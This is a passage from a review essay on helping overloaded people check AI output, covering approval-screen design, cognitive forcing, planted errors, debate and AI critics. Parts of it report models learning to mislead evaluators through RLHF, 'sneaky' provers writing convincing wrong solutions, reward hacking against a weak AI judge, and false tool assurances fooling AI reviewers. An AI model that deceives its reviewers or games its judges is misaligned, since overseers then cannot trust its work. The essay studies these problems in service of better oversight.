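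Stating a rival answer may help because it gives people something to believe in place of the false claim, as when children heard that modis are mean. For AI output, this is still mostly an inference from psychology. But VArify lists other possible matches for a search term, and one researcher used them to correct the heart-disease search. Fok and Weld also predict, but did not test, that when an AI system recommends the nearest of three maze exits, showing people the shortest path to each exit will help them, while showing only the path to the recommended exit will not help much.

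A rival claim helps the developer most when a quick test can show which claim is true. The tool might show "the login check runs for every account" beside "the login check runs only for new accounts", and the developer could test them by trying an old account with a wrong password. But if the agent writes both claims, it may choose a rival that is easy to dismiss and leave out the real fault.

### An "unsure" button and a cheaper rejection

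Street and Kingstone's tone experiment suggests that people given an "unsure" option sometimes choose it instead of guessing "true". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offered a similar option, "Insufficient information to confirm", in their second study and counted it as correct for some tasks. They did not compare people with and without the option, and their third study allowed only yes or no. People who can consult an AI system also seldom admit that they don't know, so the option may get little use.

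If the developer presses the button, Jarmak recommends sending the claim to a named person with the question to decide, the options, the evidence and the reason the system cannot settle the matter. The tool should also show which work is on hold. Jarmak uses a similar arrangement but has not measured whether it saves attention or catches more faults. Unless a colleague has time to review these claims, the button only moves the overload to someone else. If the developer refers six of her 60 daily outputs and each takes eight minutes to review, the colleague needs 48 minutes a day.

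There is better evidence on how the effort of rejecting a claim affects people's decisions. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a figure missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared in the regression models.

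The extra work therefore seems to have raised people's criterion for rejecting a figure without much changing how well they told right figures from wrong ones. Removing such work should lead people to miss fewer wrong figures but reject more correct ones.

A tool can also make faults easier to repair. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends suggesting specific corrections where possible, because choosing one takes less effort than writing one. For *From Watching to Steering* (2026), Yan, Lei and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. When an agent went wrong, these users could let it continue and risk spreading the mistake, or restart it and lose the good work. The researchers' tool, VibeTrace, lets a person return to the faulty step, correct it and continue from there. The paper reports that people understood what the agent had done and diagnosed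 errors better with VibeTrace than with ordinary logs. The comparison does not show whether easier repairs made people more willing to reject a patch.

### When evidence only reassures

The main objection to adding evidence is that people may treat its presence as a sign that the answer is right. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Yet when the model was wrong, sources raised participants' average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, and some said links made an answer more credible. Twenty-nine said they had gone against an answer because it had no sources, which could lead people to reject true answers.

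Charts and tables can have the same effect. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experts on this kind of database put too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking graphics. Students in their own first study took repeated entries and row order as signs of importance, although neither meant anything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents through spot checks and rules of thumb. People who work this way may notice evidence far more often than they read it.

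Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers overall, even though most people ignored them, so the objection does not show that designers should leave evidence out. But it does give them a reason to ask whether a feature would look different if the claim were false. A test that an old account fails would look different, as would a passage from an independent source or a search box containing the wrong city. The agent's own summary could look the same, as could a flowchart of its plan, a row of links that nobody opens or a tick based on the agent's report. These last features mostly reassure people, although a summary can help someone find the evidence.

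### A redesigned approval screen

Suppose a coding agent changes the login code so that a check runs only for new accounts, but wrongly writes in its note that the check is still in place. On the usual review screen, the developer sees this note at the top, a green tick beside "All tests passed", and a collapsed log of the agent's steps. She can approve with one click, but has to write a comment to request changes.

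| Usual screen | Redesigned screen | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| One summary of the patch | Separate claims, each beside the lines of code it describes | The list of requirements did best in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, though the tasks differed |
| "All tests passed", with a tick | The result of a named test for each claim, or "not tested" | Ticks based on the agent's account may have made people more confident in wrong answers |
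| A folded log of every step | The steps that bear on each claim, with the full log one click away | People needed only about a quarter of the steps in the traces that Zhang and colleagues examined |
| No stated doubts | "I found no existing test for old accounts" | Some people found errors by reading the agent's assumptions |
| The agent's claim alone | The rival claim "the check runs only for new accounts", with a test that separates the two | Stated alternatives helped children reject false claims, but the benefit for AI output is an inference |
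| Approve or request changes | A third button, "Cannot tell", which sends the question to the person responsible for the login code | An "unsure" option reduced guesses of "true" in a laboratory, but nobody has shown that passing claims on works |
| A comment needed only for a rejection | One click for either decision, with the failed test attached to a rejection and the agent sent back to the faulty step | People missed more errors when rejection took extra work in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, and users asked Yan and colleagues for a way to correct single steps |

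The developer now sees "Old account, wrong password: logged in" beside the claim that the check is still in place. She can reject the patch without searching the log or explaining the fault. The company's build system should run this test, and someone other than the agent should write it, because an agent that writes both the code and the test may make the same mistake in each.

The new screen could make checking worthwhile for her as well as for the company. In the earlier example, a check saved her only 36 seconds on average because each rejection led to 40 minutes of further work. If the screen cuts that work to 10 minutes, a check saves her 0.05 × 0.6 × (60 − 10) = 1.5 minutes on average.

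No experiment has tested this combination of changes. The company could try both screens on a mix of sound patches and patches with planted faults. It could count wrongful rejections as well as missed faults, because one-click rejection will probably lead developers to reject more sound patches. Some of the planted faults should be ones no claim on the screen mentions, such as a change that writes passwords to a log file. Developers could miss more of these with the new screen if they read the claims and stop reading the code.

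## Interfaces that delay or slow acceptance

The redesigned screen still lets the developer approve a patch with one click before looking at any of the evidence, which some researchers think is the main fault. Well over half of the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source, so better evidence may help little until something makes reviewers think before they accept.

Researchers use the term *cognitive forcing* for interface steps that delay or slow a person's acceptance of an AI's claim. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A hospital may require doctors to work through a checklist, rule out an alternative or pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Cognitive forcing acts while a person is deciding, unlike courses on bias, which try to improve later decisions.

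Interfaces that delay acceptance of AI advice usually take one of three forms. An AI code review tool might hide its note until the developer has read the code and recorded whether the login check still runs. It might instead make her wait for the note, or show it only if she asks.

On the Spinozan model, having a reviewer decide before she reads the AI's claim should help because she has nothing to disbelieve yet. On the effort account, a wait could help because she will lose the time anyway and may as well spend it on the code, but this works only if she has nothing else to do.

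### Swapping ingredients with a faulty adviser

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the founding experiment on cognitive forcing with AI advice. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who were shown pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time and otherwise suggested replacing a different one.

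Some people worked without AI. Others immediately saw its advice and an explanation, and some of them also saw a confidence score when the system was uncertain. The rest had to choose before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Each person tried two of these arrangements, with 12 meals counted in each.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
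| Removed the AI system's wrong choice, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient, when the AI system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the AI system's mistakes than people without AI. Overall performance did not improve, apparently because people rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Without cognitive forcing, people who had the AI system's advice removed the right ingredient in 56% of all meals and in 8% of those where the system was wrong, which implies about 72% of those where it was right. The same calculation gives about 67% with cognitive forcing, though a difference of five points could easily be chance.

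In signal detection terms, these rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2 without cognitive forcing and 0.5 with it, while the response criterion (c) falls from about 0.5 to 0.2. With cognitive forcing, people may have become somewhat better at spotting the AI's errors, but they also became more willing to reject its claims, whether right or wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forms of cognitive forcing, so the experiment does not show which is best.

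Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the interventions, though the ratings were less clear-cut. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the system less and were less willing to use it again, but those differences were not statistically significant. The stronger evidence is a correlation: when the AI system was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

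The researchers also split participants into two halves by *need for cognition*, meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Cognitive forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57% in the high group. In the low group, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that cognitive forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. But both groups became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI system was wrong, and a significant result in only one group does not show that the effect differed between them. The high group, which seemed to benefit more, also liked the forcing designs less, while the low group did not mind them.

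The benefit does not always carry over to other tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Advice that appears only after a disagreement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed advice from an AI system. In three experiments, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI system's verdicts were correct for 92.5% of the pairs.

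In the first experiment, 80 people saw the system's verdict immediately for half of the pairs and had to request it for the other half. They requested it only 27% of the time, apparently mostly when they were unsure, and then tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. When they did not request it, they avoided some of the system's errors but also made mistakes that it would have corrected. Overall accuracy did not reliably differ between the two conditions.

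In the second experiment, people always saw the verdict but had to ask for a score of how similar the system judged the faces to be. They seem to have asked when they doubted the verdict. People who asked were less likely to follow the verdict and did worse when it was right. So the same kind of button can attract people looking for reasons to reject an answer as well as people who want one.

In the third experiment, 86 people made their own decision first and saw the AI system's verdict only if it differed from their own. They could then change their minds. When the system was right and they were wrong, they kept their own answer 41% of the time. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

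The final decisions in this experiment complicate that conclusion. The percentages below follow from the published rates.

| | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts that matched the final decision | 28% | 38% |
| Right verdicts that contradicted the final decision | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Correct decisions | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People rarely changed their answer to match a wrong verdict that appeared after they had decided. But on about a quarter of the pairs that the AI system misjudged, they had already made the same mistake. The system then showed no verdict, so nothing prompted them to look again. Once we include these cases, people ended up agreeing with the AI system more often, both when it was wrong and when it was right.

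People's first answers were wrong on 26% of the face pairs that the AI system got wrong, compared with 11% of those it got right, so some faces are apparently hard for both people and the system. A developer and a coding tool may likewise overlook the same unusual case, so a review tool should not treat their agreement as proof that the code is correct. Because the AI system made only three errors in each block of 40 pairs, the experiment provides more evidence about how people treat correct verdicts than wrong ones.

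### Early and late access to a chatbot

Making people start without AI takes time, and a University of Chicago study shows how much that can matter. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine they were city council members considering a settlement offer from a company that had contaminated the water supply. Participants read seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending their decision.

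Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only for the first third of the time, some only for the last third, and some not at all. Essays gained points for making valid arguments, citing the documents and assessing how trustworthy they were, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

| Average essay score | Early access | Access throughout | Late access | No access |
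|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start did about twice as well as those who got it late. Many in the late group said they could not use it effectively in the time left. When people had 30 minutes, those who got it late did better. The differences between individual groups at 30 minutes were not statistically significant, but the overall change in pattern between the two time limits was (p < .001).

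When time was ample, people who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than people who had no chatbot, with about as many arguments. Some first argued only against the settlement, then asked the chatbot for the pros and cons and added arguments in favour. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents than those without it.

Zhi and colleagues measured how well people argued, not whether they accepted wrong answers, and they found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. But their experiment showed that the same delay can help someone with half an hour and hurt someone with ten minutes. Overloaded reviewers are usually closer to the ten-minute case.

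### Planted errors

Airports also use *threat image projection* to keep screeners from accepting bags as safe too readily. The software inserts a stored picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener spots the threat, a message appears saying it was a test. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the system makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance.

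A company could do the same by planting faulty patches. The tool would have to withdraw any that the developer approved, just as a projected gun never reaches an aircraft.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle on students who searched for rare letters among similar ones. In their first experiment, the target letter appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays that always contained it, and pointed it out after each answer, students found more targets in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with 32 students, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

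Planted targets helped people find only similar targets. When students looked for both T and O but the planted displays contained only one of these letters, they became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen more often in the planted displays, without examining more of each display. A developer who keeps meeting planted patches with a missing security check may therefore get better at finding missing checks but still overlook a change that writes passwords to a log file.

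Becker and colleagues think planted targets improved sensitivity, because false alarms did not rise. But false alarms were so rare that a small rise would be hard to see. If 1% of the displays without a target had drawn a false alarm, a shift in criterion large enough to raise detection from 68.0% to 75.6% would have increased that rate only to about 1.8%.

Chen and Howe (2016), *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had students search for simulated tumours under two arrangements with about the same workload. Either two people checked every image, or one person checked each image and the time saved was spent on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The planted targets led people to report more real targets but also more false ones. Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in sensitivity over double checking and advised against a clinical trial. With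 only about 14 people doing the first check in each experiment, they could have missed a modest gain.

A shift in criterion may still be useful if missed errors do far more harm than false alarms. Suppose the developer reviews 1,000 claims, of which ten are false, and sets her criterion to maximise correct decisions. With a d′ of 2.12, she catches about one of the ten. If the company plants 100 more false claims, 10% of the claims she sees are false. If she adjusts to that rate, she catches about five of the original ten, but she also rejects about 18 sound claims instead of at most one. She also has 10% more claims to review.

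Field evidence is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted threat image projection than at other airports, but the two groups of airports may differ in other ways. Collecting results also takes work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016) found that airports had not sent complete results to the national database, which limited the use of those results in training. GAO now lists its recommendation to fix this as implemented.

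### What friction costs an overloaded reviewer

The main objection to all these methods is that they take time and attention that an overloaded reviewer lacks. If the developer had to wait 30 seconds before deciding on each of her 300 outputs, she would lose 150 of her 480 minutes. In Chen and Howe's first study, people took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear with planted targets in use, compared with 13.5 seconds under double checking. The extra time may be well spent if reviewers have it.

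According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), more accurate AI could make checking harder, because people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare. Even a well-motivated supervisor can check only a limited amount of work.

An overloaded person can also use the wait to do something else. Participants in the meal experiment could do little for 30 seconds except think about the meal, but the developer can answer a message and return when the button lights up. That adds a second task to the one the pause was meant to protect.

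Research on searches for rare targets gives another reason to doubt that delays alone help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Jeremy Wolfe and others tried seven remedies for missed targets. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, and they increased false alarms. Chen and Howe explain that a delay can prevent errors in easy searches, where people press "absent" out of habit before they can stop themselves, but not in difficult ones. An "Are you sure?" box might likewise keep the developer from accepting by accident without making her read the fifth file.

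People may also learn to click through the extra step. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether they do. When Anthropic's testers reviewed permission requests, they rejected fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which suggests that they might. Users could likewise get used to dismissing a box that reads "Have you considered why this might be wrong?"

Defenders of friction reply that designers can reserve it for the claims that matter most. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most effective forms only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, taking into account the AI system's uncertainty and the person's motivation. Kokje and colleagues favour delayed advice for passport control and healthcare, and immediate advice where speed matters more or the AI system far outperforms people. An interviewee in Communications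 of the ACM expects professionals to tolerate friction in high-stakes work, but says ordinary users abandon systems that demand too much thought.

This reply answers much of the objection about time. A 30-second step on 15 of the developer's outputs takes under eight minutes a day, and she may be less likely to dismiss a step she seldom sees. However, friction would then depend on the same risk filter as selective review and have the same blind spots. The psychiatric experiment also shows that high stakes alone do not make cognitive forcing work.

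### When friction helps with checking

Whether friction conflicts with cheaper checking depends on what the reviewer has to do during the extra step. Suppose the step already completes part of the check, worth s minutes of the c minutes that the whole check takes. Once she has been through it, finishing the check pays if

p × q × L > c − s.

In the earlier example, a check saved the developer an average of 1.8 minutes, so she skips it if it takes three. If she spends a blank wait on other work, s stays at zero, so she still skips the check and has lost the waiting time too. But if the screen makes her spend a minute and a half of the check trying an old account with a wrong password, the remaining minute and a half is less than the 1.8 minutes the check saves, so it is worth finishing.

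The check still takes her three minutes and saves her only 1.8, so she has a reason to look for a way round it, while the company has a reason to insist on it because it gains 30 minutes. Friction can bring her behaviour closer to what the company wants, but if her quota stays the same, she will probably take the three minutes from other patches.

Making overseers decide before they see the AI's answer can cancel the benefit of a quick check. Anyone can see in seconds whether a drawn path crosses the wall of a maze, but someone who must first find her own path loses that advantage. So does a developer who must work out the cause of a slowdown before she sees the tool's diagnosis and a test that would confirm it. Deciding first makes more sense when no quick check exists and the overseer knows enough to form her own view.

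The two approaches combine best when the required step is a quick check. For a patch to the login code, the tool could have the developer predict whether an old account with a wrong password will get in, then show her the test result before enabling the approve button. That might take 20 seconds. Even if she clicks through without thinking, the screen still shows her "Old account, wrong password: logged in", whereas a blank countdown would show her nothing about the patch.

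## Debate, critique and other ways of giving the work of doubt to AI systems

The redesigned screen can show the developer a failed test only if somebody thought to write that test. For most patches, finding the fault takes the most effort, and a second AI system could look for it. The developer would then start from a stated objection, such as "old accounts now skip the login check", and only have to decide whether it is right.

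This is the main idea behind scalable oversight, which researchers developed mostly for training AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes answers that people rate highly more common, whether they are right or only look right. Other AI systems can help a rater judge answers she couldn't judge alone, but she still has to understand their help in the time she has.

### What happened to evaluators after training on approval

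Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people misjudged a model's output before and after training it on a signal meant to imitate human approval. People had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program.

| Error rate of the evaluators | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
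| Story questions, signal based on ratings of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, signal based on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The story questions had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the model supplying the training signal never saw the stories, so it could not reward correct answers. The model being trained saw versions so short that about 87% did not contain the answer. When they fixed these faults and changed to a newer model in one of the three set-ups, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human part of the study. The table therefore shows how badly evaluators with a deadline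 can do after a flawed training run, but is weak evidence about a sound one. It also cannot show how much the deadline mattered, because all the evaluators had the same one.

### Two models argue and a person decides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question. Over several rounds, each system can attack what the other has said, and then a judge picks an answer. If the developer used debate to check her patch, one system would argue that the login check still runs for every account, and the other would argue that it does not. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that survives refutation.

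In a debate, AI systems take over the developer's search for counter-arguments. Even if she readily accepts claims, she cannot agree with both sides, because they contradict each other. She still has to judge which side's evidence is better and when she has read enough.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy, though a useful AI system would be wrong less often.

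In early experiments, debates of one or two turns written by people did not help judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

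The judges chose when to stop, and a small charge for each extra round stood in for limited time. A judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. Suppose she is 80% sure, and expects that one more round would leave her 90% sure of one answer or the other. Her expected score before the charge is then −0.72 if she stops and −0.47 if she continues. The gain of 0.25 is five times the charge, so she should go on.

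Even so, in a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong decision, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 46%, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence. There were only about two dozen wrong decisions, and some had several causes. Still, inattention was one of the most common reasons for error, even though these judges had no queue of other claims to get through.

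When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a reliable difference. But GPT-4 argued poorly. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. The null result is therefore weak evidence about current systems.

Debate soon gave better results with better AI debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and had GPT-4 Turbo write several versions of each argument, from which another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly when they saw only the question and possible answers, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Letting them question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. A reviewer could therefore read a finished transcript,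 which takes less time than a conversation.

These judges were also right more often when they were more confident. They answered 65% of the questions with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were right. About 77% of their other answers must have been right too. A "Cannot tell" button for answers below 75% confidence would therefore have sent roughly a third of the questions to somebody else, even though the judges had answered most of those correctly.

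In both experiments, the judge had no access to the story, so debaters helped partly by finding the relevant passage, whereas the developer can open the code. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined how much this difference in access matters, using weaker AI models in place of human judges on nine kinds of task. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When only the debaters could see the source text, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but it did worse than giving the judge the text. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge and debaters had the same information, debate offered a small advantage or none over the judge answering alone.

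Kenton and colleagues also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use them. A lone adviser convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judge was much better at noticing wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People usually know more about a claim than those judges knew about the stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Debate's advantage over consultancy was large for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics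 it was 4.7 points, which could be chance.

People in their study also accepted one-sided advice readily. The published figures imply that, after a consultancy, people rejected 37% of the wrong positions and 16% of the right ones. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.67 and a criterion (c) of 0.66, which is a lean towards acceptance. When the adviser wrongly contradicted someone who had started with the right answer, the person gave it up about half the time. A judge with the same sensitivity and no lean would have been right 63% of the time. People were right 70% of the time after debates, which suggests that debate helped them tell true from false, as well as offsetting their lean towards acceptance by presenting both sides.

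*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study. In it, 507 people answered questions about little-known technologies, such as whether there are safety concerns about "mirror life". The researchers arranged the groups so that about half of the people began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028) after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

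| Accuracy of human judges | Before | After a debate | After one-sided advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people arguing | about 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 arguing | about 50% | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues | 61–63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% (debate), 51% (advice) | 58% | 49% |

Debate did better in every row except the one with GPT-4. Judging from the percentages, the newest result comes from about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the final nine-point gap could easily be chance. The debate group also started below 50%, which left more room for improvement. Even after a debate, people were wrong about 42% of the time.

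Confidence was a weaker guide to accuracy here than in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. People who judged after reading a debate were right 61% of the time. Keeping only judgements made with at least 85% confidence raised this to 75%, but excluded almost three quarters of all judgements. Pooling several people's judgements after a debate, with more weight on the confident ones, helped less. The group decisions were right 65.3% of the time, about four points more than for single judges. Discussion among the judges added nothing to what they had gained by reading. A company short of reviewers would have to use a lot of their time to gain those four points, since three votes on a claim require three people.

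### An AI system that is usually right

In all these experiments, the right answer was equally likely to be on either side. At work, one side is the coding tool's own claim, and the developer knows the tool is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *Confirmation bias*. They told people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose difficult questions that it answered correctly 75% of the time.

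In the first study, 192 people discussed each question with the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. If the arguments had helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, overall accuracy would probably have improved, unless the effect was too small to detect. They may instead have made people more willing to reject the model's answers, whether right or wrong.

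In the second study, people researched the model's answers online, and some also received the model's guidance on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare oversight methods with believing the AI system. This baseline is hard to beat when the system is usually right. In the first study, a person who accepted every answer without reading any arguments would have scored 75%.

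### A critic that looks for faults

A critic reads an answer and lists objections to it, as one side of a debate would, but nobody replies. The developer no longer has to search for the fault or put an objection into words. She still has to decide whether each objection is real and whether the critic has missed something.

OpenAI trained such a critic for code, CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors put subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several AI-written critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had caught it. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these ratings.

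CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors reviewing code alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, so haste does not explain the difference. McAleese and colleagues attribute it mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

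The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. To control this, the researchers had it write many critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

r + λn,

where r is the predicted quality rating, n is the number of passages criticised, and λ is a number the researchers set. A higher λ favours longer critiques, which find more real faults and more imaginary ones. Raising λ is thus much like lowering a reviewer's criterion.

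Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them but less often added their own. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, which may be easier than finding bugs.

False alarms can still use up all the time that a critic saves. Suppose a critic reads the developer's 300 outputs, 15 of which are wrong, and is as accurate as she is when rested, flagging 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 12 wrong outputs and about 28 sound ones, and checking them at eight minutes each will take her about five and a half hours. If she confirms 80% of the wrong outputs it flags, she catches nine or ten errors, compared with six when she used the filter in the earlier example. But if the critic flags 30% of the sound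 outputs, she has about 97 outputs to check, which takes 13 hours.

The critic also changes which checks are worth her time. At the earlier figure of 60 minutes per missed error, an eight-minute check of a flagged output saves her about 14 minutes on average, because almost a third of those outputs are wrong, while the same check of an unflagged output saves about half a minute. She will sensibly stop reading the unflagged outputs, which is how complacency starts, and the three errors among them will go through.

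She could also send back everything the critic flags without looking. She would stop 12 errors, more than by checking, but also return about 28 sound outputs a day. That might be acceptable if a coding agent can easily fix or defend each returned output. Otherwise, she would be relying too much on the critic instead of the coding tool.

Whether a critic deserves attention depends on both the critic and its reader. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found this with AI judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem, another could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, so their sensitivity rose.

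In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Those judges also checked much less after reading the critique, and reported its objection as testimony without verifying it. With only five combinations, this pattern is no more than a plausible hypothesis, but it suggests that a company should test whether its critic spots wrong answers better than its reviewers do before asking them to read its critiques.

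For someone with little time, the most useful finding may be that one critique provided nearly all the benefit. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. If the same is true of people, the developer needs to read only the answer and the best objection to it.

### Answers written to be checked

A model could also learn to write answers that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) tested this with grade-school mathematics. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was right. A larger model, the prover, was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with right solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions, and the cycle repeated.

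As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so a solution that looks easy to follow may still be wrong. Developers would release only the helpful prover, and the sneaky one exists to make the verifier harder to fool.

This method shortens the check itself, which lowers c in the checking rule (p × q × L > c). It leaves the whole verdict to the reader, who has to go through the steps and notice if one fails. It also produces fewer right answers than training a model only to be correct. And the verifier could learn only because the researchers knew the right answers. They hoped that later work would need few such labels or none, as it would have to for a patch whose faults nobody has found yet.

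### AI reviewers that trust their tools

If people are the bottleneck, a company might let an AI system judge the debate too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. When the judge rated the model's answers alone, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate throughout training and closed 45% of the performance gap the researchers measured. But they warn that without limits on the model and the critic, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

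AI judges can also be too trusting. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had AI models look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, with notes from a code analysis program. The setup closely resembles the developer's problem with the login check. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false warnings that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared each false note with a true one about the same operation. They tested 11 model versions from four companies on 916 pairs of functions, each containing a flawed function and its repaired version.

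False assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never reliably reduced accuracy and often improved it, because models that read them searched for the check and found it. The models also disputed false alarms much more often than false assurances.

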